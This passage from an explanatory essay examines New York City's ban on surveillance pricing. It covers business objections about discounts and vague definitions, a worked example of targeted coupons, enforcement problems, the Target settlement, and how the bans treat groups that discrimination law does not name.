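Business groups think these exemptions are too narrow. In *Partnership Testimony on Int. 891* (2026), the Partnership for New York City said an early draft of the city's bill would forbid offers such as coupons for things a household often buys, "we miss you" offers to lapsed customers, lower prices for people who leave goods in an online basket, and cheaper plans for telephone customers who are about to lose service because they can't pay. In Kim's *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (2026), a spokesman for Uber, which runs a restaurant delivery service, said the bill would make it harder for small restaurants with little money for marketing to reach customers. Julie Menin, the council's speaker and the bill's sponsor, replied that the bill would not affect discounts.

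Menin's reply is right about two-for-one offers and veterans' discounts. It is less convincing about a "we miss you" coupon, because an algorithm chooses who gets it and other customers can't ask for it. If the exemption covered such coupons, the ban would achieve very little.

The earlier example of a shop with 100 customers who would pay $10 and 200 who would pay $6 shows why. Each item costs the shop $2. With one price for everyone, the shop charges $6 and makes a profit of $1,200. If the law lets it target discounts freely, it can list the item at $10, send the 200 a $4 coupon and make $1,600, the same as with personal prices. If the law makes it offer the coupon to anyone who asks, many of the 100 will ask too. A ban therefore has to stop some discounts to affect prices. In the other example, where only 60 customers would pay $6, the same strict rule leaves those 60 without the item.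 Supporters of bans seldom acknowledge this drawback. A personal discount can also hide an increase in everyone else's price, which opponents of bans seldom acknowledge.

As a compromise, the failed grocery bill would have allowed certain offers based on a shop's own record of a customer's purchases but restricted combining that record with other personal data. This would have helped Salem little, since Kroger could still work out from its own sales records that he shops elsewhere.

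### Unclear definitions and hidden violations

Opponents also call the definitions vague. The Partnership for New York City complained that the draft covered any price based even partly on personal data, and exempted differences in cost only if cost was the sole reason for the price difference. A seller that charged more to deliver to a distant address would lose the exemption if it also considered how to keep the customer. NetChoice (2026), which represents technology companies, warned that rules differing from city to city would cause confusion and threaten discounts. That risk is greater for a small shop than for Walmart, which can afford lawyers. The council responded in part by giving small businesses a chance to correct violations before paying a fine.

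The draft covered only data collected through "surveillance technology". EPIC (2026), a privacy group, advised the council to broaden it by dropping that phrase, because the city would otherwise have to prove how a company got each fact. The phrase doesn't appear in the summary of the bill that passed.

Some well-known cases may fall outside even a broad definition. Lawmakers in New York State and supporters of the city's bill cited the tests in which Instacart charged people different prices for the same groceries. Instacart said it had assigned those prices at random. If so, it didn't use personal data to decide who paid more, and a law against doing that might not have stopped the tests. A lobbyist for Seattle's chamber of commerce said more generally, at a hearing covered by KNKX (2026), that "price variation is not proof of surveillance pricing." A rule that everyone must see the same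 price at the same moment would be easier to check, because two shoppers could compare prices on their phones. It would also forbid random tests that a shop runs only to find the best single price.

Enforcing the current bans requires proof of what data the algorithm used. Regulators can demand a company's records, but they first need a reason to investigate that company. The DCWP, the agency that would enforce New York City's ban, asked the city council to let customers sue as well, as New Jersey does. It also wanted companies to use data collected for a discount programme only for that programme. Without that limit, a company could use data from a permitted loyalty scheme to set prices that the law bans.

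Prosecutors can sometimes use existing law to challenge surveillance pricing. In 2022 Target paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit by several Californian district attorneys, who had no special law on the practice. They alleged that prices in Target's app changed depending on whether the customer was inside the shop or in the car park.

### Groups that no statute names

Gandy complained that companies sort people into groups that those people don't know about and that discrimination law doesn't list. The price bans address this more directly than any other American law. In New Jersey, a shop breaks the law if it uses a customer's data to charge her a different price for milk, and she doesn't have to show that she belongs to a protected group or find out which segment she was in.

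The exemptions fit Gandy's argument too. Pensioners, students and veterans know they belong to their group, so they can ask for their discount or campaign for a bigger one. New York's bills exempt discounts for these groups and restrict the use of groups whose members don't know they belong. Wachter proposed something similar for her algorithmic groups, but she wanted the law to examine the criteria a company uses, while the bans forbid personal pricing even when the criteria are sensible.

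But the bans apply only to prices, so a company can still leave people off a mailing list, answer their calls last or show them the expensive thermometers first. Most also concern groceries, where nobody has measured a lasting disadvantage to any group. The evidence of unequal results is much stronger for mortgages and car insurance, where unlisted groups have weaker protection. An American lender has to tell Tavani's executive why it refused him, but it can keep refusing people who resemble him. A European lender has to explain more and let him contest the decision, and from December 2027 it will have to consider in advance which groups its system might harm. He will probably still not get the loan if the forecast is accurate and uses only relevant financial facts.
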